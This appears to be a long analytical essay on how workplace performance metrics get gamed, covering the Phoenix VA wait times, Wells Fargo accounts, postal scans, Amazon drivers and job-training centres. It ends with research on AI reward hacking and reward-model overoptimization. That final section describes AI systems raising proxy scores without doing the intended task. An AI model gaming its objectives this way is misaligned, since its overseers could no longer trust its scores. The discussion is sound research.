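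A new recruit typically needs six to twelve months to build up sales, so a manager who replaces a weak salesperson in the autumn gives up sales he could have counted this year. Benson's 2013 draft of the paper compares turnover among weak salespeople late in the year. It was 5.6 per cent among those whose sales would decide whether the manager reached his quota, 18.6 per cent where the manager would miss it anyway, and 22.2 per cent where he would reach it anyway. Leniency among successful or struggling managers can't explain why turnover dipped between those two groups. A good year for the whole firm can't explain it either, because the dip disappeared when Benson used the quota of another manager in the same part of the firm.

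Managers near their quotas were also more likely to lower a salesperson's quota. Firms normally allow this only for reasons outside the salesperson's control. But a salesperson far below her quota may stop trying, and lowering it brings her bonus within reach, so she sells more before the year ends. She and her manager may then both earn bonuses, as in the parcel example. The change also makes her own figures misleading, because sales of $90,000 are 90 per cent of a $100,000 quota but 106 per cent of an $85,000 one.

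Benson attributes only 13 to 15 per cent of the quota adjustments, and of the decisions to keep poor performers, to managers' own quotas. He doesn't claim that firms would do better without quotas. Most of the poor performers stayed indefinitely, which suggests that the cost to the firm lasted well beyond the end of the year. Benson could find this without a complaint or audit because the pay software linked each salesperson's sales to her manager's quota.

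### False waiting times at the Phoenix veterans' hospital

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, wanted patients to have appointments within 14 days. One of its measures of waiting time counted the days from the "desired date", the day the patient wanted to be seen, to the appointment. A scheduling clerk entered both dates.

Suppose a veteran asks for an appointment on 3 March and the first opening is 12 May. His wait is 70 days. If the clerk cancels the booking and rebooks the same time with 12 May as the desired date, the recorded wait is zero.

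Doctors Samuel Foote and Katherine Mitchell, who had worked at the VA hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, raised the alarm. In the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), 30 of 79 scheduling staff said they had entered wrong dates that made waits appear to be zero days. The official waiting list held about 1,400 veterans, but investigators found over 3,500 more waiting who were not on it. Some of their names were only on printouts in staff desks. The investigators also found 28 patients who had clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died, but could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths.

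It is harder to establish who wanted the false dates. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Summary of Investigation* (2017) describes a joint criminal inquiry with the FBI in which thirteen clerks said they had knowingly altered dates because supervisors told them to. They implicated six supervisors, one of whom had died. The other five denied deliberately telling staff to falsify anything. Two of the five said they had misunderstood the rules and, when a veteran turned down several early openings, had treated the date he finally accepted as the one he had wanted.

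Clerks regularly reviewed reports listing every appointment set more than 14 days after the desired date. Managers said they wanted clerks to correct only genuine mistakes, but some clerks thought they had to change every entry. One clerk who stopped changing them received a verbal warning. A former department head had told his staff in an email that "the metric has to be met". Yet investigators searched about a million emails and files without finding evidence of intentional misconduct. Repeatedly giving clerks these lists may lead them to falsify entries even if no manager orders it.

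Phoenix's director had also set a goal of seeing at least 40 per cent of new patients within 14 days of the day a clerk created the appointment. One clerk said a colleague in charge of the waiting list told her to leave veterans on it until she could book them an appointment within the next two weeks. This is task selection, since she booked only the appointments that would count as successes.

Early reports alleged that senior managers had gained bonuses from the false figures. The 2017 summary supports this only weakly, because measures of access made up about 8 to 10 per cent of the director's rating. An inquiry into clinics around San Antonio, Kerrville and Austin, which the Department of Veterans Affairs sent to the federal whistleblower agency, found similar scheduling across clinics and supervisors but no bonus tied specifically to waiting times. Fear of discipline is a better explanation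 for the clerks' behaviour than bonuses are for their managers' behaviour.

The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Access Audit* (2014) then examined scheduling nationwide. KGOU's *Audit Finds 13 Percent Of VA Schedulers Told To Falsify Data* (2014) reports that 13 per cent of clerks in an anonymous survey said they felt they had received instructions to enter a date other than the one the veteran had asked for. The Associated Press (2014) reported that the auditors allowed that some of the changed dates may have been proper, so the 13 per cent is not a rate of falsification. The auditors also concluded that the 14-day target was "simply not attainable" with the available staff. The acting head of the department removed the target from employees' performance contracts.

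This should not have surprised the department. Casey (2014), in *Inspector General Finds Problems at US Department of Veterans Affairs' Medical Facilities*, counts 18 reports since 2005 on scheduling problems, long waits and poor care.

### Five thousand dismissals at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, an American bank, pressed its branches to cross-sell, or sell more products to existing customers. The bank wanted more business from each customer and used the number of products sold as a proxy. An employee who couldn't persuade a customer to open another account could raise the count by opening one without asking. Thousands of employees opened as many as 2.1 million unauthorised accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*, and in 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle investigations.

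By then Wells Fargo had dismissed about 5,300 people over sales practices in five years. Like fining the driver but not the contractor, the dismissals punished individuals and left the pressure to sell in place, so each new employee faced it too. Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reported that the board said it did not know the number of dismissals until regulators and a city official announced the penalty.

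The board's independent directors then commissioned an inquiry. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) drew on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents, and blamed a high-pressure sales culture and Carrie Tolstedt, the head of retail banking. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself*, the inquiry found that she kept the board from learning how many workers had been dismissed and tried to stop others from escalating the investigations. Tolstedt declined an interview, and her lawyers rejected the findings. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination.

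The directors had their own reasons to blame an executive. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) calls such inquiries only nominally independent, and notes that a shareholder advisory firm had recommended voting against all four directors in charge. Their account may still be true, but here too the people reporting a failure were among those who would be judged on it.

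Employees who met their targets had gained from the false accounts, and so had their managers. The board eventually penalized senior executives as well, taking back a further $47 million from Tolstedt and $28 million from the former chief executive, John Stumpf.

### Parcels scanned before delivery

The United States Postal Service requires carriers to scan each parcel where they deliver it. The scan ends the measured delivery time and shows the customer that the parcel has arrived. Some staff instead scanned parcels at the local delivery unit, before anyone had taken them out for delivery.

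Auditors began a nationwide review after noticing a growing number of doubtful scans and about 1.4 million customer complaints. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Package Delivery Scanning* (2017) recommended that the handheld scanner display a warning when someone scans a parcel at the unit, and that managers' reports track these scans.

*U.S. Postal Service* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites postal data showing that staff scanned almost all parcels accurately. Improper scans were therefore probably a small share of a very large total. Customer complaints are still useful evidence because neither carriers nor managers write them.

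The location of a scan doesn't show who wanted it. A carrier may scan a whole load at the unit to save time at each door, and her manager gets better delivery figures whether or not he asked for them. FreightWaves' *USPS responds to claims of its handling of late mail* describes a separate case in which investigators learned that staff had scanned parcels as undeliverable to stop the clock on delivery times. As in Phoenix, staff and managers disagreed about who was responsible. One employee admitted manipulating data at management's direction, but managers denied telling clerks to scan a barcode early.

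When auditors revisited 72 units, improper scans had fallen at 58 of them, according to an inspector-general summary in Postal Times, though the problem continued at other units.

### Amazon's delivery contractors

Amazon hires small companies to deliver many of its parcels. In 2021 drivers in several states told Vice that bosses at these companies had ordered them to turn off Mentor, a phone app that scored their speed, braking and cornering. A driver who had worked in Romulus, Michigan, said he was under pressure to speed and complied to avoid friction.

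Amazon gave the contractors two conflicting targets. It paid them extra for each package, and offered bonuses if their drivers' scores on the Mentor app averaged above 800 on a scale from 100 to 850, according to the Vice report quoted in The Western Journal's *Amazon Delivery Drivers Are Being Ordered to Drive Recklessly*. Drivers said they were told to drive carefully for a few hours or stops, then switch off the app.

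Suppose a driver would score 840 for two careful hours and 700 for eight hurried ones, and the score is an average over time. A record of the full day would give 728, which is too low for the bonus. If the driver turns the app off during the hurried hours, the score is 840. The recorded data are accurate but omit eight of the ten hours. The contractor collects both payments, while the driver risks a crash.

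The Washington Examiner's *Amazon drivers say they were told to turn off driving monitor app* reported that Amazon called the behaviour "unacceptable". The company had already begun requiring cameras in contractors' vans that February. Nobody can turn these off while the van is running, according to the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group critical of Amazon. Jackson (2021) reported that by September, Amazon said accidents had fallen since it put cameras in more than half of its delivery vehicles. Drivers complained that the cameras marked them down when other cars cut in front of them.

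Contractors do not control the cameras' records, which should make hiding bad driving much harder. But the cameras do not reduce the number of parcels on a route, and they are little help with a faulty seat belt. Drivers also had to inspect their vans before and after each shift. Slashdot's *Amazon Delivery Companies Routinely Tell Drivers To Bypass Safety Inspections*, quoting a CNBC report from July 2021, describes contractors who told drivers to hurry through the check and ignore damage. A contractor that took a van off the road could lose a valuable route, and the driver could lose a shift, so both had a reason to pass an unsafe van.

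These accounts came from drivers and from messages that reporters saw. They show that some contractors gave such orders, but not how many of the more than 1,300 companies then delivering for Amazon did.

### Tracing a false figure to its source

A false entry under a clerk's login proves only that somebody used that login. A spike at a threshold, like the one in ambulance response times, doesn't show which level of the organisation produced it. Following the same worker under different managers helps separate the manager's influence from the worker's.

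One clerk in the Phoenix inquiry had worked for several supervisors. At an earlier VA hospital, she said, supervisors insisted on zero-day waits, and she entered the appointment date as the desired date. A supervisor in Phoenix told her that this was "cheating" and taught her to ask veterans what day they wanted. In December 2013 she began working under someone else, who told her to keep the gap between the two dates within 14 days, and she went back to entering false dates because she feared a write-up. If her account is right, whether she recorded dates honestly depended on her manager. But two other clerks said the supervisor who had corrected her told them to alter dates, which he denied.

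Gaming also distorts combined figures more than random error does, because it tends to produce errors in one direction. If 100 clinics each report an average wait with a random error of about ten days either way, most of the errors cancel, and the national average is wrong by about one day. But if every clinic reports ten days too few, the national average is ten days too low, however many clinics there are. When postal auditors found delayed mail at 20 delivery units, 19 had reported too little, including ten that had reported none, and one had reported the right amount, according to Postal Times.

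Honest faults can add to the distortion. Phoenix's official waiting list already left out thousands of veterans, and a software error then kept 1,046 of its entries out of the national database for almost a year. A technician thought it unlikely that anyone had caused the error on purpose. Phoenix certified every year that its clerks checked a separate list of newly enrolled patients who wanted appointments, but its managers later said they hadn't known the list existed. Regional officials did not verify the certificates. One said his team had no reason to expect false information, but another admitted not questioning the certificates despite knowing that Phoenix had never fully complied with the scheduling rules.

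The Phoenix hospital lost about 23 scheduling clerks in the autumn of 2013. One of the accused supervisors told investigators that real long waits should be recorded so that the hospital could get more resources. Each wait falsely recorded as zero days hid some of the evidence that the hospital needed more staff.

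## Which metrics degrade fastest

Recorded wait times look more fragile than warehouse pick rates. A scheduling clerk in Phoenix could record a ten-week wait as no wait by retyping one date, while a warehouse picker who wants 50 more items an hour on her record mostly has to pick them. A full ranking of metrics is hard to defend, though, because "fastest" can mean several things and researchers have rarely measured any of them.

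"Fastest" might mean the shortest time until the link between metric and goal weakens. By this standard, the count of AI queries at the Chinese device maker degraded within months, and star ratings on the freelance site over years. It might also mean the largest loss, but nobody can compare a share of pointless queries with a surplus of stars. A third possible meaning is the largest loss for given stakes. The threat of a small fine was enough to make staff pad their query counts, so such counts seem to degrade even when the stakes are low, but no study seems to have measured the stakes of different metrics on one scale.

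*A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008) provides the most direct test. It estimates how the association between a measure and the organisation's true goal changes when the organisation starts to use the measure, and it found evidence of distortion in data from a public-sector organisation.

Few employers could run this test, because it requires a record of the goal itself from before and after the change. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, report that one experimental evaluation of American job training covered 16 centres, took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million. Employers use a proxy because they can't afford to measure the goal like that.

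### A good correlation can give bad incentives

A metric gives workers good incentives when the actions that raise it also raise the employer's goal. Employers naturally look for a metric that has tracked the goal closely, but past tracking doesn't guarantee this. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), the economist George Baker studied contracts that pay people for something other than what the employer really wants. He found that they generally give worse incentives than an ideal contract would, even when the worker doesn't mind risk.

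Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a version of Baker's model with two actions, which fits an office worker well. Suppose an insurance clerk can put in real effort, r, or empty activity, k, such as opening files she doesn't need. Each unit of real effort is worth $10 a day to her employer. Her strain, in dollars a day, is ½r² + ½k². The employer can pay her for points on one of two scores:

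activity score = r + 3k + luck

audit score = r + luck.

The activity score comes from software that counts a worker's keystrokes. The audit score comes from a supervisor who checks a few of her claims, chosen at random.

Before the employer offers a bonus, everyone works at the same steady pace, so the scores vary only through luck. On days when many claims arrive, the clerk types more and settles more of them, so her activity score might have a correlation of 0.9 with the value of her work. The audit score depends heavily on which claims the supervisor draws, so its correlation might be only 0.2. An employer who relied on these correlations would choose the activity score.

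Now the employer pays b dollars per point. The clerk adds each kind of activity until the strain of another unit equals the pay it earns. She chooses r = b under both scores, but k = 3b under the activity score and k = 0 under the audit score. The joint gain below is the extra value of her work minus her strain.

| Bonus per point | Real effort under either score | Empty activity under the activity score | Joint gain, activity score | Joint gain, audit score |
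|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 3 | $5 | $9.50 |
| $2 | 2 | 6 | $0 | $18 |
| $5 | 5 | 15 | −$75 | $37.50 |
| $10 | 10 | 30 | −$400 | $50 |

The employer's best bonus for the activity score is $1, which achieves a tenth of the gain available from the audit. If the bonus is above $2, the clerk wastes more effort than the extra work is worth.

In general, if two actions add f₁ and f₂ to the goal and g₁ and g₂ to the metric, the best bonus is

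(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) ÷ (g₁² + g₂²).

Gibbons divides the relationship between a metric and the employer's goal into scaling and alignment. Scaling is how much workers' actions move the metric compared with the goal, and the employer can correct for it by changing the size of the bonus. Alignment is whether the same actions move both, and no choice of bonus can correct for poor alignment.

One drawback of the audit is that a clerk's pay depends on a few randomly chosen claims, so it will vary by chance from month to month. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes metrics by their distortion and their risk. In the example, the audit would be as poor a choice as the activity score only if its risk burdened the clerk nine times as much as her effort, even if the activity score carried no risk.

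The example also shows a weakness in the test of association. If all the clerks respond to the bonus by adding the same amount of empty activity, the activity score still has a correlation of 0.9 with the value of their work. The correlation falls only if some clerks fake more than others. Clerks can therefore waste a great deal of effort on a metric without weakening its correlation with the goal.

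### Activity scores and the price of faking

How easy a metric is to fake, relative to doing the real work, matters more than almost anything else about it. Suppose empty activity earns m points for the strain that would earn one point through real work. In the clerk's case, m is 3. With the best possible bonus, the metric captures 1 ÷ (1 + m²) of the ideal gain, which is about 92 per cent when m is 0.3, half when m is 1, and 1 per cent when m is 10.

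For keyboard and mouse activity, m is very large. A mouse jiggler, which keeps the cursor moving, costs little and needs no effort once running. In 2024 Wells Fargo, the bank whose branch staff had opened the false accounts, dismissed more than a dozen people in its wealth and investment management business for what it called "simulation of keyboard activity". Bloomberg reported the dismissals, citing notices the bank filed with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers.

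The dismissals confirm that staff at a large employer faked activity and that the employer could detect some of it. They provide little evidence of how common faking was, because the notices leave out employees who weren't caught. They also don't show whether the work suffered, since an employee who had finished her work by three o'clock could have used the same device as one who had done nothing all day. However, the risk of dismissal gives employees a reason not to fake activity.

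Activity scores would be weak guides to output even if nobody faked them. An analyst who spends an hour reading a contract may look idle, while one who retypes a table by hand looks busy. There is little direct evidence on what these scores predict. The closest comparison is the study of engineers at JetBrains, where spending on AI tokens was only loosely related to output even though no target applied. The two large reviews of electronic monitoring compared monitored people with unmonitored ones, so a manager can't use them to judge whether the person with the highest activity score did the most work.

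A pick rate is harder to inflate this way than a keystroke count. A picker can scan an item twice, but the stock count will then be wrong, and Amazon has other reasons to check the stock. Most keystrokes have no second record to check them against.

### Job-training centres that chose when to be measured

Control over the record also matters, and workers can use it in subtler ways than entering a false figure. Under a 1982 law, the Job Training Partnership Act, more than 620 local centres trained poor Americans for work. The goal was to raise trainees' earnings above what they would have been without training. The US Department of Labor couldn't observe that, so its main proxy was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case. Centres that beat their target received modest budget increases.

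Each training centre decided when to close its cases. In an earlier programme that used similar measures but attached no money to them, some centres kept unsuccessful trainees on their books for two or three years after last seeing them. The department therefore required centres in the new programme to close a case after 90 days without training.

Courty and Marschke found that centres almost perfectly timed their use of the 90 days they had to close a case after training ended. If a trainee had a job when training ended, they closed the case that day, before she could lose it. If she found a job within that time, they closed the case as soon as she started work. If she found none, they waited until the last day. Employment rates would have been about 20 per cent lower if centres had reported each trainee's status on the day training ended.

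Some caseworkers may have had an honest reason to wait, such as keeping a case open to go on helping someone look for work. The year-end behaviour is harder to excuse. Suppose a centre has a 64 per cent target and ten jobless trainees whose cases it can close now or next year.

| Result so far | Rate now | Rate after closing the ten cases | Best choice for this year's award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 of 200 employed | 75% | 71% | Close them now, since the centre still beats its target |
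| 130 of 200 employed | 65% | 62% | Wait, or the centre misses its target |
| 100 of 200 employed | 50% | 48% | Close them now, since this year's award is already lost |

Real centres followed this pattern, closing the cases of jobless trainees sooner when the centres were doing very well or very badly. It is hard to see how this could have helped the trainees.

The centres that gamed closing dates most produced the smallest gains in earnings per trainee. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke conclude that gaming took resources away from training. Watching every case for the best closing date does take staff time. But weak centres also had more need to improve their figures by other means, so part of the correlation may exist because poor training led to gaming.

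#### How the department revised the measures

In 1990 the department began to measure trainees' jobs and earnings three months after their cases closed, and centres adapted again. Courty and Marschke surveyed managers by telephone in early 1994, and nine of the eleven who answered this part said caseworkers had started tracking trainees until the follow-up date. One centre rang trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Others paid for childcare, transport or clothes, or urged employers to be patient with a new recruit. All the managers said contact stopped after the third month.

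There were few managers, and most answered from memory, but their answers suggest that the new measure moved the centres' attention from one date to another. The gaming also changed, because a centre could improve the old figure just by choosing a date, but to improve the new one it had to help somebody keep a job for 13 weeks, which benefits that person even if she loses the job in week 14.

A further revision, which took effect in 2000, extended the follow-up to six months, added a survey of trainees and employers, and introduced a comparison of earnings before and after training. The comparison should have given centres less reason to pick people who would have found work anyway. But it is also flawed, because people tend to enter training just after their earnings have dipped, and many of them would have seen their earnings recover without training.

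Courty and Marschke read these revisions as learning by trial and error. Local managers learn how to influence a measure by working with it every day, and distant officials find out later. Courty and Marschke acknowledge that politics could also explain some changes. For instance, the firms that sold classroom training had lobbied against a cost measure that the department dropped in 1990.

How long a bad metric does harm depends on how quickly the people in charge notice, as well as on how quickly workers learn to game it, which complicates the idea that a metric has a natural lifespan. The first major revision came eight years after the law, and the next came ten years after that. The study doesn't establish how soon after 1982 centres learned to use the 90 days, but they clearly had years to profit from it.

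In "Dynamics of Performance-Measurement Systems" (2003), Courty and Marschke model how organisations manage measures as gaming comes to light. They conclude that nobody can tell how open a measure is to gaming until people have a reason to game it, so the only way to find a good measure is to try it. This is slightly overstated, because some gaming is predictable. Although the department may not have foreseen phone calls in week 10, an employer that pays for mouse movements could have predicted that workers would use mouse jigglers.

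### Thresholds, audits and extra measures

The year-end cases existed only because the award depended on reaching a threshold. A centre paid in proportion to its employment rate would have had the same incentive at 65 per cent as at 75. Gibbons makes the same point about any reward that jumps at a quota, since a worker's incentives then change from day to day with her total so far, and she has no reason to continue once she passes the quota. But thresholds also confine the gaming to people near them. Proportional pay would give everyone a reason to fake results, as the token leaderboards did. Thresholds probably affect who games a metric and when, more than how much the metric degrades.

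Verification prevents false entries but does little to stop other kinds of gaming. An auditor who checked the centres' files would have found that the trainees had jobs on the dates recorded. Electronic logs made it hard for truckers to falsify their hours, and drivers then sped. The same limit applies to firms. The European Union rates new cars by their carbon emissions in official tests, and Reynaert and Sallee documented sharp increases in gaming of these ratings. They also calculated that car buyers gained on balance even though the ratings became less accurate, because manufacturers saved money and passed much of it on in lower prices.

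An audit also can't correct ratings that people inflate to avoid hurting the worker, as employers did on the freelance site, because nobody can prove that an employer was less satisfied than she claimed.

Adding more measures does little to prevent gaming if one trick improves them all. The job-training centres were measured on employment and also on cost, which was their spending divided by the number of trainees in work when their cases closed. A centre could improve both by timing its closing dates well. If it spent $600,000 and recorded 60 people in work, its cost was $10,000 each. If better timing let it record 75, the cost fell to $8,000.

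An extra measure is useful if it responds differently to faking than the original measure does. If the insurance firm could detect keystrokes too regular to come from a person, it could subtract three points for each unit of empty activity, and the activity score would reward only real effort. The law school rankings of U.S. News, an American magazine, combined several indicators with published weights, but schools still cut full-time enrollment to raise their median test scores and created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

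### Does hiding the formula help?

If schools game a formula because they know the weights, the publisher might keep them secret. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted civil service candidates to study everything because they couldn't predict the questions.

In one model, an employer needs a worker to do two tasks but doesn't know which one the worker finds easier. For example, a technician might be able to complete 12 repairs in a day, 10 inspections, or 6 repairs and 5 inspections. If each repair or inspection earns two points, she gets 24 points for doing only repairs and 22 for doing both, so she never does inspections.

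Suppose instead that her employer tosses a coin after the work is done to decide which task earns three points a unit and which earns one. While she works, she doesn't know which task will earn more.

| | Repairs earn three points | Inspections earn three points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 repairs, no inspections | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| 6 repairs, 5 inspections | 23 | 21 | 22 |

A technician who does only repairs still earns more on average, but she risks a very bad day. If she dislikes risk, she will give up two points on average to avoid it, so she will do both tasks. If she doesn't mind risk, she will keep doing only repairs.

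In Ederer and colleagues' model, random weights can beat any published formula when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other, or when she is very averse to risk and the employer measures her performance accurately. They do worse than some published formula if she has no private knowledge of which task suits her, if she is so tolerant of risk that she won't do both tasks, or if the employer doesn't much mind unbalanced effort. Random weights expose the worker to risk in every case, and the employer may have to raise pay to keep people who could work elsewhere on clearer terms.

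The remedy also only encourages people to divide their effort between two useful tasks. It doesn't stop them from using a jiggler that would raise the score under either set of weights. The technician knows both possible formulas, and her employer hides only the result of the coin toss, which she can't discover by asking around. A fixed secret formula is easier to work out over time, as the centres' managers did with their measures.

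Real platforms often hide much more. *The Invisible Cage* (2021), by Hatim Rahman, follows freelancers on an online labour platform. The platform had introduced a score with undisclosed criteria so that it could distinguish between freelancers more meaningfully. Rahman drew on more than three years of interviews, archival records and his own observations as a registered user.

The freelancers knew the score mattered but couldn't tell what raised it. Some experimented with ways to improve it, while others limited what they did on the platform to protect their score. Their choice depended on how much they relied on the platform for work, whether their score had fallen, and how successful they already were.

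Secrecy therefore left freelancers under pressure to raise their scores but made their efforts less productive. A freelancer may be gaming the score when she tests a theory about it, or when she turns down a difficult client because a poor outcome might count against her. She doesn't learn how to do better work from either. If an error lowers her score, she can't show that it is an error. Rahman's study documents these problems well, but it wasn't designed to test whether the hidden score reflected good work better than the old ratings had.

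Courty and Marschke suggest a milder form of secrecy, in which officials check whether a trainee has a job on a random date within a long window. The centre knows what counts as success but not when officials will check, so it has to attend to the whole period. Tax authorities use the same principle when they choose whom to audit. An employer could likewise tell the clerk exactly what a good claim looks like but not which claims the supervisor will read.

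### A rough order

The table ranks metrics from those that seem to degrade fastest under similar stakes to those that seem to last longest. The order is a judgement, because the studies share no common scale. It rests mainly on how easily a person can raise the number without doing the work, and on whether anyone else holds a record that would contradict it. Input counts belong near the top and audited outcomes near the bottom, but the evidence would also fit a different order for the rows between them. Differences in stakes can also overturn the order, since an activity score that no manager reads will last longer than an output rate used to decide who keeps a job.

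| Kind of metric | Typical failure | Best evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input counts, such as activity scores, tokens and AI queries | Filler and simulated activity | Filler fell from 31 to 18 per cent of queries when the Chinese company's target halved | High that they degrade quickly |
| Self-reports | False entries, or a convenient choice of date | Courty and Marschke on closing dates; ambulance times; waiting times in Phoenix | High that it happens, low on how quickly |
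| Acceptance rates | Taking bad jobs to protect the rate, or spacing out refusals | Uber's changes in California, which coincided with new fares and the pandemic | Low |
| Ratings | Raters give high scores to avoid doing harm | Private scores on the freelance site rose once their averages became public | High on the direction, moderate on the pace |
| Handle times | Transferred and shortened calls | The arithmetic of the incentive, with no good count of how many agents act on it | Low |
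| Output rates | Less care, or output held back to avoid a higher quota | Roy's pay records for holding back; Amazon's disputed injury studies for care | High for holding back, moderate for care |
| Audited outcomes | Choosing easy cases, or quick fixes timed for the audit | Courty and Marschke on the three-month follow-up | Moderate that they last longest |

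## The case for the analogy with AI specification gaming

The ranking of workplace metrics depended mostly on how easily workers can raise the number without doing the work. AI researchers also ask how easily a system can raise the scores used to train and test it without doing the intended task.

1. Workers and AI systems both choose actions by a proxy for somebody else's goal.
2. Some of the actions open to them raise the proxy without serving the goal.
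3. More optimisation pressure finds more of these actions.
4. So the damage that worker metrics suffered is a guide to the damage that AI objectives will suffer.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the three premises, because workers could still be a poor guide to AI systems if the two differ in a way that affects the damage.

### Does an AI system choose by a proxy?

A picker who sees her rate on a screen can decide to work differently. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, doesn't need any such decision. A program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program's rule for choosing actions, called a policy, so that the actions that earned more become more likely. The program doesn't have to want the reward, just as breeding the fastest dogs produces faster puppies whether or not any dog cares about speed.

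The premise therefore holds for AI only in a broader form, that the proxy determines which actions persist. This is enough for the argument, because an action that raises the proxy without advancing the goal will spread either way.

One metric can influence the behaviour of people and software at once. Thomas and Uminsky describe how Google treated watch time on YouTube as a sign that viewers were happy with what they found. According to Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer there, this favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who came to believe that the rest of the media was lying watched more YouTube. A video maker could work this out and choose her subjects accordingly, and a recommendation algorithm could promote the same videos just because they kept people watching.

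### When a proxy can rise while the goal suffers

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) the proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, π scores better on the proxy but is really worse.

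Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If she rewards the robot only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). If she rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so leaving out the kitchen is safe.

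The proxy stops being safe if the robot can clean a room on some days and not others. Cleaning only the attic, every day, scores 1 a day on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the attic every other day and the kitchen every day averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward, so the proxy now gives the worse policy the higher score. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a system can mix its actions in any proportions, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score.

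This establishes the premise for AI systems, but in a weak sense, because the definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, and training may never come near it. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative for this reason. If nearly every objective is hackable, a designer also can't use the label to tell a risky objective from a fairly safe one.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later used a more practical test. They start from a base policy, such as the way people normally drive, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. A system is reward hacking if it optimises the proxy and ends up with less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes, but a policy that optimised it did worse than typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate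 Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the 2022 definition, and proves that rewards repaired by its method can't be hackable in this sense.

The 2024 definition also suits workplaces, because it compares results with what happened before anyone optimised the metric. The four-hour target in English emergency departments was hackable under the 2022 definition, since a placeholder admission stopped the clock without helping the patient. But hospitals probably weren't hacking it under the 2024 definition, because fewer of the affected patients died than would have without the target.

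### Pressing harder on a learned reward

Testing the premise about pressure requires experiments that vary the pressure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, reported such experiments in 2022, using language models from the GPT-3 series, which are now far behind the best systems.

Developers often train a language model on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is the proxy, and what people really prefer is closer to the goal.

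Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels. They could then optimise against a proxy and check the gold score at each step.

They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other way was reinforcement learning. In both, the gold score rose at first and later fell, and these curves fitted it well:

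best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

R is the gold score, set to zero for the model before optimisation. The distance d measures how far optimisation has shifted the model's answers from the original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient α determines the early gain, and β determines the loss that builds up as d grows. Both coefficients depend on the optimisation method and the reward model.

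For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives the n needed for each step in d. The example below uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain (αd) | Loss (βd²) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The best result comes at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. Someone watching only the proxy score would see it keep rising and have no reason to stop. In the reinforcement learning curve, the loss grows with the logarithm of d, so the decline is gentler. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score would peak at d ≈ 2.7 and return to zero at d ≈ 7.4. Gao and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning curve probably doesn't hold very close to the starting point.

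"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" presents a best-of-n curve that was chosen using results for up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Few findings about workers have passed a similar test.

The loss shrank when the reward model was larger or had learned from more comparisons, which agrees with the workplace evidence that a better measure can withstand more pressure. But another result goes against the premise that ability adds to optimisation pressure, which implies that a more capable language model should exploit the proxy more. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. With only two sizes, this isn't strong evidence. The larger model may also start with better answers but not search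 any harder, whereas a veteran picker knows more tricks.

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure, as the answers moved away from those the proxy had learned to judge. They expected no adversarial gaming because their models weren't powerful enough to actively manipulate the proxy, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that were. Their setup also left out any gap between people's judgements and what they really want.

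### How often the true reward falls

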